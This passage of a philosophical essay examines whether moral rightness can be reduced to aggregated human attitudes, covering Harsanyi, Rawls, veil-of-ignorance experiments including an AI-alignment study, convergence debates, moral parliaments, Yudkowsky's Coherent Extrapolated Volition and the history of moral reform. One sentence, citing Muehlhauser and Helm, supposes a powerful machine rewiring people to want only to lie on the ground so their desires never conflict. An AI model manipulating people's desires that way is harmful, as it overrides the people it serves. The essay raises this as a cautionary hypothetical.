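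Harsanyi could defend this last condition by saying that a rational person cares about the odds and not about where they come from. That is plausible when someone really faces both risks, but nobody faces the identity lottery, which is a way of imagining everyone's position. The fifth villager doesn't benefit from the fact that he might have been born next door. An observer who treats the two lotteries differently is still impartial, because she gives herself an equal chance of being each villager.

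### Gambles that everyone prefers

Unanimity seems harder to object to, since there would be nobody to complain on behalf of. But unanimous preferences among gambles depend on what people don't know. When the villagers draw lots, each prefers the lottery to the dry valley. Whoever loses, four people end up at 12 and one at 4. A planner who thinks this is worse than having all five at 10 knows before the draw that she will think so afterward. Greaves cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who argue that we should decide as we would with full information. This principle conflicts with unanimity among gambles if we also think that moving welfare from better-off to worse-off people is an improvement.

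Such a planner can obey expected-utility theory. Suppose she adds the logarithms of the welfare that people end up with. She gives the dry valley 11.51 and either kind of flood 11.33. These are the totals from Sen's objection, but the villagers there were cautious and would have refused the lottery. Here all five want it, and she overrules them. That is a real objection to her choice, and a defender of a mind-dependent theory has to say whose attitudes justify overruling them.

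Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object to unanimity on other grounds. They think people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. All five villagers might favor the reservoir because each expects to win the only fishing license. At least four of them are wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that the reservoir is good for them. Harsanyi avoids this problem by assuming that everyone assigns the same probabilities, but real voters rarely do.

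### Rawls's original position

Rawls agreed that principles of justice should come from an impartial choice but rejected the way Harsanyi's observer makes it. In Rawls's original position, people choose principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* summarizes it, they do not know their status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They know only the characteristics and interests they share as free and equal moral persons. Rawls argued that they would adopt the difference principle, which requires inequalities of income, wealth and authority to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* connects this with the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad.

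In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls admits that maximin is usually a poor guide, but he thinks it suits the original position for three reasons. The people choosing have no reliable way to estimate probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure, and the alternatives could leave them in positions they could hardly accept. They are also choosing permanently, so they should not agree to terms they might be unable to honor. In the valley example, the worst place is 10 if the valley stays dry and 4 if it does not, so maximin favors keeping it dry, which protects the fifth villager. However, Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for individual decisions such as whether to build a reservoir.

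Rawls objected that Harsanyi's observer has no evidence for giving himself an equal chance of being anyone, even though the choice will determine his whole life and he must be able to justify it to his descendants. Harsanyi replied with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maximin, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome, he should stay in New York because the plane might crash. Harsanyi also argued that a person who follows maximin still relies on probabilities, since she acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain.

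The Chicago example does not refute Rawls, because he restricted maximin to cases that meet his three conditions, and the job offer does not meet them. But it makes the condition about gains above the minimum look important. Suppose one arrangement leaves the worst-off person at 10 and everybody else at 11, while another leaves that person at 9.9 and everybody else at 20. If 9.9 is enough for a decent life, it is hard to believe that people would care little about the difference between 11 and 20. R. M. Hare compared the choice to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, not because they always want the best possible worst case. Rawls later conceded, in his 1995 introduction to *Political Liberalism* (quoted on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, 2014), that a reasonable conception of justice might replace the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum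 and then improve social well-being subject to that minimum.

Harsanyi can say that the equal chances are not estimates and only express equal concern for each person, which makes them less vulnerable to Rawls's complaint about evidence. Rawls can reply that equal concern does not require averaging. We could instead ask whether the person in the worst position could accept an arrangement, whoever that person is.

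### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi and Rawls were both guessing what people would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tried to find out with groups of five people in Florida, Manitoba, Maryland and Poland. Participants learned about four principles: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average, maximizing the average above a guaranteed floor, and maximizing the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. They then passed a test and made practice choices for small sums. Finally, each group discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and, in most versions, had to agree on one unanimously by secret ballot. The chosen principle limited the possible payoffs, and each member then drew an income class at random. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked its distribution at random.

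Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters cut the discussion short. Among the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximize the lowest income (the difference principle) and ten chose to maximize the average. About three in four chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. That minimum averaged between roughly $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the North American sites and about $19,700 in Poland. Other experiments have also found little support for the difference principle. Teng, Yang and Wang report that 13.7% of subjects followed it in one study and 9% in another.

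These results are strong evidence against maximin as a prediction, but weaker evidence against Harsanyi. Frohlich and Oppenheimer equate his view with maximizing average income, but his observer adds up utilities. An extra dollar may add less utility for someone who already has many. Their sample problem illustrates the difference.

| | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average, if all classes are equally likely |
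|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| Distribution 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| Distribution 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| Distribution 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

Maximizing the lowest income selects distribution 4, and maximizing the average selects distribution 1. Maximizing the average while guaranteeing everyone at least $13,000 selects distribution 3. Harsanyi's observer also chooses distribution 3 if he is equally likely to be in each class and his utility is the logarithm of income. A group that asks for a floor may therefore be choosing roughly as Harsanyi predicted.

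Joshua Greene and his colleagues drew a conclusion closer to Harsanyi's. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Some participants first said what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. They then made more utilitarian choices about a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, self-driving cars and a real donation to charity. According to Huang and colleagues, the effect is not explained by anchoring on the earlier answer, reasoning about probabilities or simply taking other people's perspectives. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, a later study by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, found that the same exercise increased support for giving scarce ventilators to younger patients, first with 414 participants and then with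 1,276. Older participants had opposed favoring the young but supported it after the exercise.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, see these findings as further support for consequentialism. The findings are good evidence that the exercise reduces self-serving bias, but they do not distinguish well between Harsanyi's sum and its rivals. Suppose killing one person would save five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the killing goes ahead, and a one in six chance if it does not. She can prefer the better odds without adding up utilities or taking any particular attitude to risk, and maximin ranks the two options equally, because the worst result is death either way. The exercise also leaves out the fact that one person would be killing another, which is what opponents of the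 killing care about.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the idea to an AI assistant. Online participants each harvested trees in a group with three computer bots, and some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, either to collect as many trees as possible, which helped people with good fields, or to collect for the most disadvantaged players. Some knew which field they had when they chose, and the others chose behind a veil of ignorance. In the table, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil.

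| Study | Participants | Version of the task | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of descriptions | No significant effect |

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval in study 1 runs from 2.7 to 37.6. The choices also tended to last. After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked for another choice. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Of the people who had chosen behind the veil to collect as many trees as possible,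 only 29% kept that principle when they stood to gain by switching.

Harsanyi's observer treats the choice behind the veil as a gamble, but the participants did not seem to treat it mainly as one. In study 1, their attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2%. Participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying the choice rather than reporting what led to it. But an earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, also suggests that people consider more than risk. Behind the veil, they gave the worst-off more priority when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves, although the gamble was the same.

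The participants who helped the worst-off seem to disagree with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, who almost never maximized the lowest income. Part of the difference may be that Weidinger and colleagues offered no principle with a guaranteed floor, so anyone who wanted one had to choose between the extremes. The researchers recommend testing such principles. The wording mattered too, since the effect on choices was not significant without the descriptions. All the participants had to live in the United Kingdom, and the researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they would like the experiment repeated in other regions and with other uses of AI.

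None of these experiments can show that a principle is right if rightness is independent of attitudes. They carry more weight if rightness is what impartial people would choose, but people in a laboratory only approximate impartiality. One of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants, for example, said he expected to make a great deal of money in later life, and argued accordingly.

### Which premises an opponent can drop

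Impartiality does not require adding utilities. The weighted sum follows from assuming that individuals and society both satisfy expected-utility theory and that society respects unanimous preferences among gambles. Impartiality only makes the weights equal. The rules below all treat the five villagers alike and use the welfare figures as utilities.

| Rule | Premise it gives up | Flood, fifth person loses | Flood, loser drawn by lot |
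|---|---|---|---|
| Add utilities | None | Better than a dry valley | Better than a dry valley |
| Add logarithms of expected utilities | Expected-utility theory for society | Worse | Better |
| Add logarithms of the utilities people end up with | Unanimity among gambles | Worse | Worse |
| Compare only the worst possible places | Both | Worse | Worse |

An opponent can also deny that individuals obey the axioms. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that people's choices fit a utility function. If they don't, there may be no suitable utilities to add. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites work on combining incomplete preferences, which assigns each person several utility functions instead of one. A person who cannot compare a solitary life of study with life in a noisy family might have incomplete preferences.

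Impartiality is therefore compatible with several verdicts about the valley. Harsanyi's argument suggested that the four villagers who think flooding is wrong might be confused or biased, but they need not be. Most of these alternatives, however, give little help to an opponent of the reduction claim. The two rules that use logarithms still take people's utilities and return a verdict, and they meet May's conditions, as Harsanyi's sum does. Comparing only the worst places fails positive responsiveness, because a gain to someone better off cannot break a tie, but it still uses only the villagers' utilities.

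To do more than replace one aggregation rule with another, the opponent needs a reason to depart from people's preferences that does not come from those preferences. Moral attitudes could supply one. All five villagers might want the lottery for themselves and still think it wrong to stake anyone's livelihood. But Harsanyi's theorem also covers moral attitudes. If the villagers' moral attitudes toward gambles and the social ranking both satisfied the axioms, and the ranking respected unanimous moral judgments, it would order options by a weighted sum of the villagers' moral utilities. It would not have to do so if the villagers thought no benefit could justify even the tiniest chance of ruining a neighbor, because their attitudes would then violate the continuity axiom.

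## What follows when idealized attitudes disagree

If all five villagers would reach the same moral attitude after learning everything relevant and thinking it through, a theory of mind-dependent rightness could use that attitude without Harsanyi's theorem or any other rule for combining attitudes. But some might still disagree, and a defender of the reduction claim can then argue that only aggregation could turn their idealized attitudes into an answer. This argument depends on whether such disagreement is likely and whether a theory has to give an answer when it happens.

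### Smith's case for convergence

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, reads Smith as claiming that nobody has a reason to do anything unless the desires of all fully rational creatures would converge, and that we can have some confidence that they would. For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief, deliberates correctly and wants her desires to fit together. This description does not specify what else she wants, and if it did, convergence would be trivial.

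Smith allows that rational people may differ over whether they prefer beer or wine. He treats such a preference as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to the wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for what Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, but he opposes being cruel even if he comes to want to be. Full convergence therefore requires rational people to share their ideals and to agree about which of their preferences are ideals. Some ideals have little to do with morality. A man may now want to dress fashionably even if he later stops caring about fashion, without thinking that badly dressed people are immoral or irrational.

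Smith gave two arguments that reasons require convergence. Without it, he thought, people who discuss reasons would be talking about different things, since each would mean reasons for himself. Sobel replies that two people can argue about whether Ann has a reason to move house, because they are arguing about what Ann would want if she deliberated well, which is a matter of fact, like the effects of red wine on the body. Smith also thought that desires lose their authority if they depend on what a person happened to want at the start. Sobel answers that his liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this sense and still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. If reasons required complete convergence, one rational dissenter would leave everybody without a reason to avoid pain.

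Smith argued that desires would converge because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has settled disputes that once looked hopeless. But Sobel observes that much of this agreement came from factual mistakes, religious authority, persuasive speakers, or audiences in no position to object, and that it was mostly among people who already shared a moral vocabulary. Smith needed convergence among all possible rational agents, however different they are at the start. Convergence among actual humans is not enough, because if it were, Sobel remarks, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

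In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) calls his earlier attempt to establish convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modeled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each reaches reflective equilibrium, adjusting his principles and his judgments about cases until they fit together. Each also examines the other's premises and finds good grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To show that one of them has reasoned badly, we would have to know whose premises deserve belief. We cannot settle that by picking the premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because that truth was supposed to consist in what ideal reasoners agree on.

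Smith has since replaced this argument with one about what makes someone good at being an agent. An ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do. Other people or her own earlier choices can stop her, so she is more reliable in a world where all agents want everyone to be able to learn and to get what they want, and want not to interfere with one another. Smith concludes that all ideal agents have these desires to help and not to interfere. Even if this is correct, an ideal agent has to balance the two desires according to their strengths, and they conflict in the reservoir case, where helping four people means interfering with a fifth. Smith thinks his argument supports a morality of duties and not utilitarianism, but the two shared desires do not obviously determine how large a gain would justify the flood.

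### Whether reflection brings people together

Studies of real people give some idea of how far reflection leads toward agreement. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organizers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and then take the survey again. The polls on rankings mentioned earlier suggest that discussion may lead people to order the options along one line, but they can still disagree about which option on that line is best. Two villagers may both think the only question is how high to build the dam, while one wants 30 meters and the other wants no dam.

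Philosophers' moral judgments depend on how cases are presented, though we might expect people who reflect on such cases for a living to have steadier judgments. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases, in which saving five people means killing one, depended on the order in which they read the cases. Wording also affected their judgments, as it affects other people's. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programs to fight a disease threatening 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving all 600. When the description mentioned 200 people saved, 72% chose the certain program, but only 22% chose it when an equivalent description mentioned 400 deaths.

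Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less susceptible to the wording of their version of the puzzle than other academics. Specializing in the issue, having a stable opinion beforehand, and having to pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites Tversky and Kahneman's work as evidence that a single person's preferences can be incoherent.

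These results raise a problem for the idea that each person has one idealized attitude. If a philosopher's verdict depends on which case she reads first, her idealized verdict may depend on which argument she considers first. The same person could then have several equally ideal versions who disagree with one another.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter modeled a community whose members deliberate under numerous constraints and are each certain to reach a reflective equilibrium of their own. They still found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Because the model contains no real people, it shows that coherent individuals need not agree, but not how often humans would disagree.

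The experiments and polls cannot show what people would think under ideal conditions either. Participants in a deliberative poll spend a short time on an issue and remain partly ignorant and partly biased, so any remaining disagreement may come from those limits. The philosophers' disagreement may also come from such limits, because an ideal judge would presumably not be swayed by wording. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, since people may converge because they read the same briefing or want to get along with their group. Sobel's point about history also applies, since participants usually share a country and much of a moral vocabulary.

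### Three options for the valley

Suppose Shinger and Shcanlon are both advising the villagers, who can now also build a low dam that would bring half the gains and half the loss. Shinger judges each option by total welfare. Shcanlon, who follows Scanlon's original test, judges each option by the strongest objection any one person has to it, compared with the other options.

| | Each of the four | The fifth person | Total welfare | Strongest objection |
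|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley dry | 10 | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| Build the low dam | 11 | 7 | 51 | 3 |
| Flood the valley | 12 | 4 | 52 | 6 |

Shinger ranks flooding the valley first, the low dam second, and leaving the valley dry last. Shcanlon ranks the three options in the reverse order. In this hypothetical case, both are fully informed and impartial, and neither will ever persuade the other.

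### No right answer, or one for each person

On Firth's definition, to call an act wrong is to claim that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. In 1955 Richard Brandt objected that the traits Firth gave ideal observers do not guarantee that they would all react alike. Two observers could know everything, favor nobody and be consistent, and still react differently because they grew up differently. Brandt had done fieldwork among the Hopi, whose children sometimes tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. He looked for a factual belief, such as that birds feel no pain, that would explain why the Hopi objected to this less than he did, but he did not find one.

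Firth replied in the same volume of the journal that his definition can be defended against Brandt's objection, because it concerns what "wrong" means, and that meaning does not depend on whether observers agree. If Shinger and Shcanlon are both ideal observers, it is false that every ideal observer would disapprove of the flood, and also false that every ideal observer would approve. The flood is then neither right nor wrong. If one villager calls it right and another calls it wrong, their claims are still incompatible, but both are false.

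The drawback is that Firth's absolutism gives no verdict in this case, and it would give none in many others if ideal observers often disagreed. It also implies that the council does nothing wrong if it floods out the fifth villager. Firth could require ideal observers to have a trait that Shinger lacks, such as special concern for whoever loses most. But the definition would then favor one side of the dispute, and he would need to justify the trait without assuming that the flooding is wrong.

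Alternatively, there may be a right answer for each person. Lewis's "we" covers only those who would respond alike, so Shinger and people like him could truly call the flood valuable while Shcanlon and people like him truly denied it. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the reference website Arbital, describes a theory that leads to a similar position. On this theory, a person who asks what is right is asking about her own extrapolated volition, which her current mind determines even though she does not know what it is.

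The article compares this with counting apples. A person can miscount the apples on a table, and a pill that changes her count does not change how many there are. Similarly, a pill that made her want to murder people would not make murder right. It would only make her want to do something other than what is right. Unlike Michael Smith, Arbital does not require right answers to persuade every rational being. An AI that wants only to make paperclips may have made no mistake in reasoning, and its indifference is not evidence about what is right. But if Shinger's and Shcanlon's extrapolated volitions differ, the two seem to be talking past each other, as on the simplest version of Dreier's relativism.

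Andy Egan tries to avoid this with a relativism about value. Some thoughts are about whoever is thinking them, so two people can have the same thought and only one be correct. If Ida and Jay both think "I am late," the thought may be true for Ida and false for Jay. Egan holds that the thought that something is valuable works in roughly this way, and that each thinker's own dispositions determine whether it is true for her. Shinger accepts the same thought that Shcanlon rejects, so they have a common subject. It is less clear why they should keep arguing once each knows that the other is correct in his own case.

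None of these views aggregates attitudes, because each answer depends on one person's attitudes. They also do not settle what the council should do with a valley that Singer's and Scanlon's followers share.

### Indeterminacy and compromise

The question may also be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which of several answers is right. A man who has lost some of his hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. On one common treatment of such cases, a claim is true only if it holds on every acceptable way of drawing the line. Here the acceptable ways are Shinger's standard and Shcanlon's. The low dam is definitely not the best option, because it comes second on both standards, but it is indeterminate whether the best option is to flood the valley or to leave it dry.

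If the villagers may choose any option that is not definitely inferior, they may flood the valley or leave it dry, but not build the low dam. They would have to choose between the two extremes in some other way, such as by tossing a coin. This result is uncomfortable because the low dam is the only option that neither adviser ranks last.

A weighted compromise gives the opposite result. Suppose we score each adviser's favorite option 10 and his least favorite 0. Shinger gives the low dam 5, because its total is halfway between the other two options' totals. Shcanlon compares the strongest objection to each option. He gives the low dam 7.5, because the objection to it is a quarter of the way from the weakest of these to the strongest. We give Shcanlon 60% of the weight and Shinger 40%.

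| | Shcanlon's score | Shinger's score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley dry | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Build the low dam | 7.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Flood the valley | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The low dam wins, although neither adviser ranks it first. Of these responses to disagreement, only the compromise aggregates attitudes, and only it allows an option to be right when no one's idealized opinion ranks it best.

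The result depends on two choices that Shinger's and Shcanlon's attitudes do not settle. The first is how much weight each person gets. If Shcanlon has more than two thirds of the weight, the valley stays dry, and if he has less than 40%, the villagers flood it. The second is the scale. We could measure everything in units of welfare instead of stretching both scales to run from 0 to 10. For Shinger, flooding the valley is then 2 units better than the worst option, and for Shcanlon, leaving it dry is 4 units better than his. With the same 60 to 40 weights, leaving the valley dry scores 2.4 and the low dam scores 2.2.

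The villagers' need for a single answer does not show that there is a fact about how they should act, so a defender of the reduction claim cannot use it to show that some compromise must be right. If no fact beyond people's attitudes makes Shinger or Shcanlon right, it is hard to see what would make 60 to 40 right. The defender could instead suppose that both advisers would approve of settling lasting disagreements by this compromise. That would be a better argument, but it requires the advisers to agree about the method after failing to agree about the valley.

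### A parliament of theories

The weights could also stand for how likely each view is to be correct. Nick Bostrom, in work with the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed a moral parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person takes the option with the most votes. But Bostrom suggested that the delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, so that delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats cannot ignore the rest.

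Suppose the council thinks Shcanlon's theory is 60% likely to be true and Shinger's 40%. If the delegates all vote for their favorites, they treat the outcome as a 60% chance of a dry valley and a 40% chance of a flood. This gamble is worth 6 on Shcanlon's scale and 4 on Shinger's. The low dam is worth 7.5 and 5, so both groups gain by agreeing on it.

Here the parliament reaches the same result as the weighted sum, but it needs no common scale because each group compares the options only on its own. The two methods can disagree, as they do with weights of 70 to 30. The weighted sum then favors leaving the valley dry, which scores 7 against 6.75 for the low dam. The delegates would still choose the low dam, because both groups value it above the gamble, at 7.5 to 7 for Shcanlon's group and 5 to 3 for Shinger's.

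This does not make the low dam right, because each theory ranks another option higher. The parliament is a method for acting sensibly when one theory is true and nobody knows which. If Shinger and Shcanlon have finished reflecting and no further fact could show that either is mistaken, the probabilities used to allot delegates no longer measure anything. The council could still use the method as a fair way to live with the disagreement, but it would need another basis for allotting delegates, such as how many villagers hold each view.

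### Acting only where wishes agree

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a very powerful AI that would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In predicting those wishes, it would account for how people would influence one another as they grew up further together.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" describes three things that can weaken an extrapolated wish. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person could come to want any of several things. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as not wanting a banana when you have one and complaining when you don't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. Agreement is stronger when more people share it, when they have stronger feelings or more settled reasons, and when there is little clear opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference in 60% of people might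 lose to a strong, clear one in 10%.

Blocking an action should also be easier than requiring one. If our distant future selves were 80% likely to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand, Yudkowsky thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake but would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. When predictions become too uncertain, the AI should leave the question open, ask its programmers or shut down safely instead of guessing.

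Suppose 60% of people would come to agree firmly with Shcanlon and 40% with Shinger. The AI would not flood the valley, because most people would oppose it. It probably would not build the low dam either, since that also requires positive agreement and nobody considers it best. The valley would stay dry, but the AI would not have concluded that this was right. If the reservoir already existed, the AI would probably leave it in place out of the same caution. Such a rule violates neutrality, one of May's conditions for aggregation, although it clearly takes account of how many people want something and how much.

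Yudkowsky expects agreement partly because the wishes of people who hate each other, like Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. He also expects some disagreements to disappear once people know the facts and think more clearly. This is plausible for hatred, but it does not resolve the disagreement between Shinger and Shcanlon, who both care about all five villagers but differ on what caring for all of them requires.

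Yudkowsky accepts that his AI may find nothing that humanity wants. The designers may then try other reasonable definitions of wanting, for instance by extrapolating people's wishes further, but only a few. If they tested hundreds until one produced agreement, they would be creating the agreement themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a cruder way to create it. A powerful machine that had to satisfy everybody's desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because such desires never conflict. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to predict how people's wishes would develop, not to replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy.

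Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky withdraws the rules about agreement and blocking from the AI's initial design. If changing a rule always requires a compromise, people may never be able to remove that requirement. He instead wants the first system mainly to work out what system people would choose to replace it, and the rules might return at that stage. He also admits that the extrapolated wishes of a majority could prevail over those of a minority. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge," who could look at the predicted result and switch the system off but could not change the result.

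Yudkowsky thinks the system would have no moral authority. He does not claim that whatever it does is right, and he thinks he would have no obligation to change his mind if it did something he disagreed with.

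## How a majority can be wrong if rightness depends on attitudes

Yudkowsky reserves the right to disagree with what all of humanity would want on reflection, but most moral reformers disagree only with what the people around them think now. In 1958, Gallup first asked Americans whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and 4% did. If a woman in that 4% had told her neighbors that nearly everyone was mistaken, most Americans today would say she was already right in 1958.

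A theory of rightness passes the reformer test if it allows a reformer to be right about a moral question when nearly everybody disagrees with her. Moral realism passes easily because it holds that opinions do not affect what is right. A theory of mind-dependent rightness has more trouble, since nearly all the attitudes around the reformer are against her. Such a theory also should not pass by making every dissenter right. George Fitzhugh, who defended slavery before the American Civil War, also disagreed with his contemporaries. Crooked Timber's *How Moral Revolutions Happen (They Had A Nightmare)* calls him "an unapologetic moral revisionist" and reports that he wanted to extend slavery to white people.

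### Counting current opinions

Suppose an act is wrong if and only if most people currently judge it wrong. The woman is then mistaken in 1958 and stays mistaken until most people agree with her. If she accepts this theory and has read the poll, she cannot consistently believe that these marriages are acceptable, because that would commit her to believing that most people accept them. She could still campaign to make them acceptable, but she would have no argument to give her neighbors, since her view is correct only if most people already share it. The majority can be mistaken about right and wrong only by misjudging what most people think.

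*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, makes a similar complaint about the view that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. Nobody's opinion could then be mistaken, which "makes moral progress impossible, and hence reflection superfluous." If rightness instead depends on counting people's attitudes, individuals can be wrong, but the majority has the infallibility that Chappell objects to.

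Gallup has kept asking its question, and its *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* gives the most recent figure in this table.

| Year | Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% |
| 1978 | 36% |
| 1997 | 64% |
| 2013 | 87% |
| 2021 | 94% |

In 1978, more than a decade after the Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage, 54% of Americans still disapproved of it. On the counting theory, interracial marriage was wrong in 1978 and had become right by 1997, and the majority was correct both times. A defender of the theory also needs to specify which question's answers to count. Gallup notes that its 1965 and 1968 surveys appear to contradict each other, because the first asked whether interracial marriage should be a crime and the second asked whether people personally approved of it.

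Polling figures do not by themselves show that the rise in support for same-sex marriage was progress, though most people would call it that. According to Gallup, support rose from 27% in 1996 to a majority in 2011. FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports that it was 65% in May 2026, six points below its peak in 2022 and 2023. Most of the drop is among Republicans, whose support peaked at 55%, and Fortune (2026) puts it at 37% in the new survey. If later opinions were better because they were later, the rise and the fall would both be progress, so anyone who welcomes one and regrets the other is using a standard other than which opinion came later.

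The figures also don't show why opinion changed. Some people may have got to know an interracial couple or given up a false belief about race. Others may have become embarrassed by their old opinion, or died and been replaced in the survey by younger people. Unlike embarrassment, correcting a false belief is a reason to trust the newer opinion.

Adding up preferences does better on the reformer test than counting moral opinions, because Harsanyi's sum can conflict with what nearly everybody thinks is right, as it does when it favors flooding the valley. In 1958 it might have favored interracial marriage, since the couples strongly wanted to marry and their marriages affected other people little. But if enough people minded strongly enough, the sum would go against the couples. In a 1977 paper Harsanyi proposed filtering out hostile preferences, such as those that come from envy, resentment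 or malice, which would protect the couples from much of the opposition.

### What abolitionists could appeal to

Theories of mind-dependent rightness have several such filters, and slavery is a good case for comparing them because many people once defended it confidently. Britain's campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s with pamphlets, petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) also credits resistance by enslaved people for the laws that ended the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

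Counting attitudes toward slavery sometimes gave the wrong answer because the count left out enslaved people. At the 1860 census, enslaved people outnumbered free people in South Carolina and Mississippi, so a poll of everyone in those states might well have condemned slavery. Counting everyone would not have helped where enslaved people were a small minority.

**Better information.** Slaveholders claimed that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers, because an owner would not cast them out when the price of cotton fell. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replies, in Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. On Firth's theory or Lewis's, approval of slavery that rests on the slaveholders' false claim carries no weight.

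However, information may not be enough. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace," was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* reports that he looked back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He knew the basic facts from his time on the ships, but perhaps he had never vividly imagined being in the hold, as Firth and Lewis would both require.

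People's attitudes can be criticized as inconsistent with each other. Condorcet opposed slavery but wanted to phase it out over decades because he feared for the economy and the owners' fortunes. Yet he thought women should have equal rights at once, since denying them was a violation. Anderson sees racial bias in the difference. A critic could correct Condorcet by applying his own principle about women to slavery. But people can become consistent in more than one way. Condorcet could have asked women to wait as well, and Fitzhugh's proposal to enslave white people would also have removed the inconsistency of enslaving only one race.

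An impartial judge, such as Adam Smith's spectator or an ideal observer, has no financial stake in a plantation. Anderson thinks that moral rules tend to favor the powerful, who have the most influence over them, and that moral inquiry needs techniques to counteract this, as medicine needs blind trials. These techniques justify more confidence in a conclusion but don't guarantee that it is true. Impartiality helps the abolitionist only if it covers enslaved people, and Ben-Moshe's slaveholders were fair only to one another.

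A planter who is ashamed of his own indifference already has a second-order attitude that an abolitionist can appeal to. The young Newton apparently had no such attitude, though he later rejected his earlier view of the slave trade. That rejection alone does not show that the change was a correction, since people can also become callous and look back on their former kindness with contempt. Lewis would have to add that Newton had come to imagine the trade more fully.

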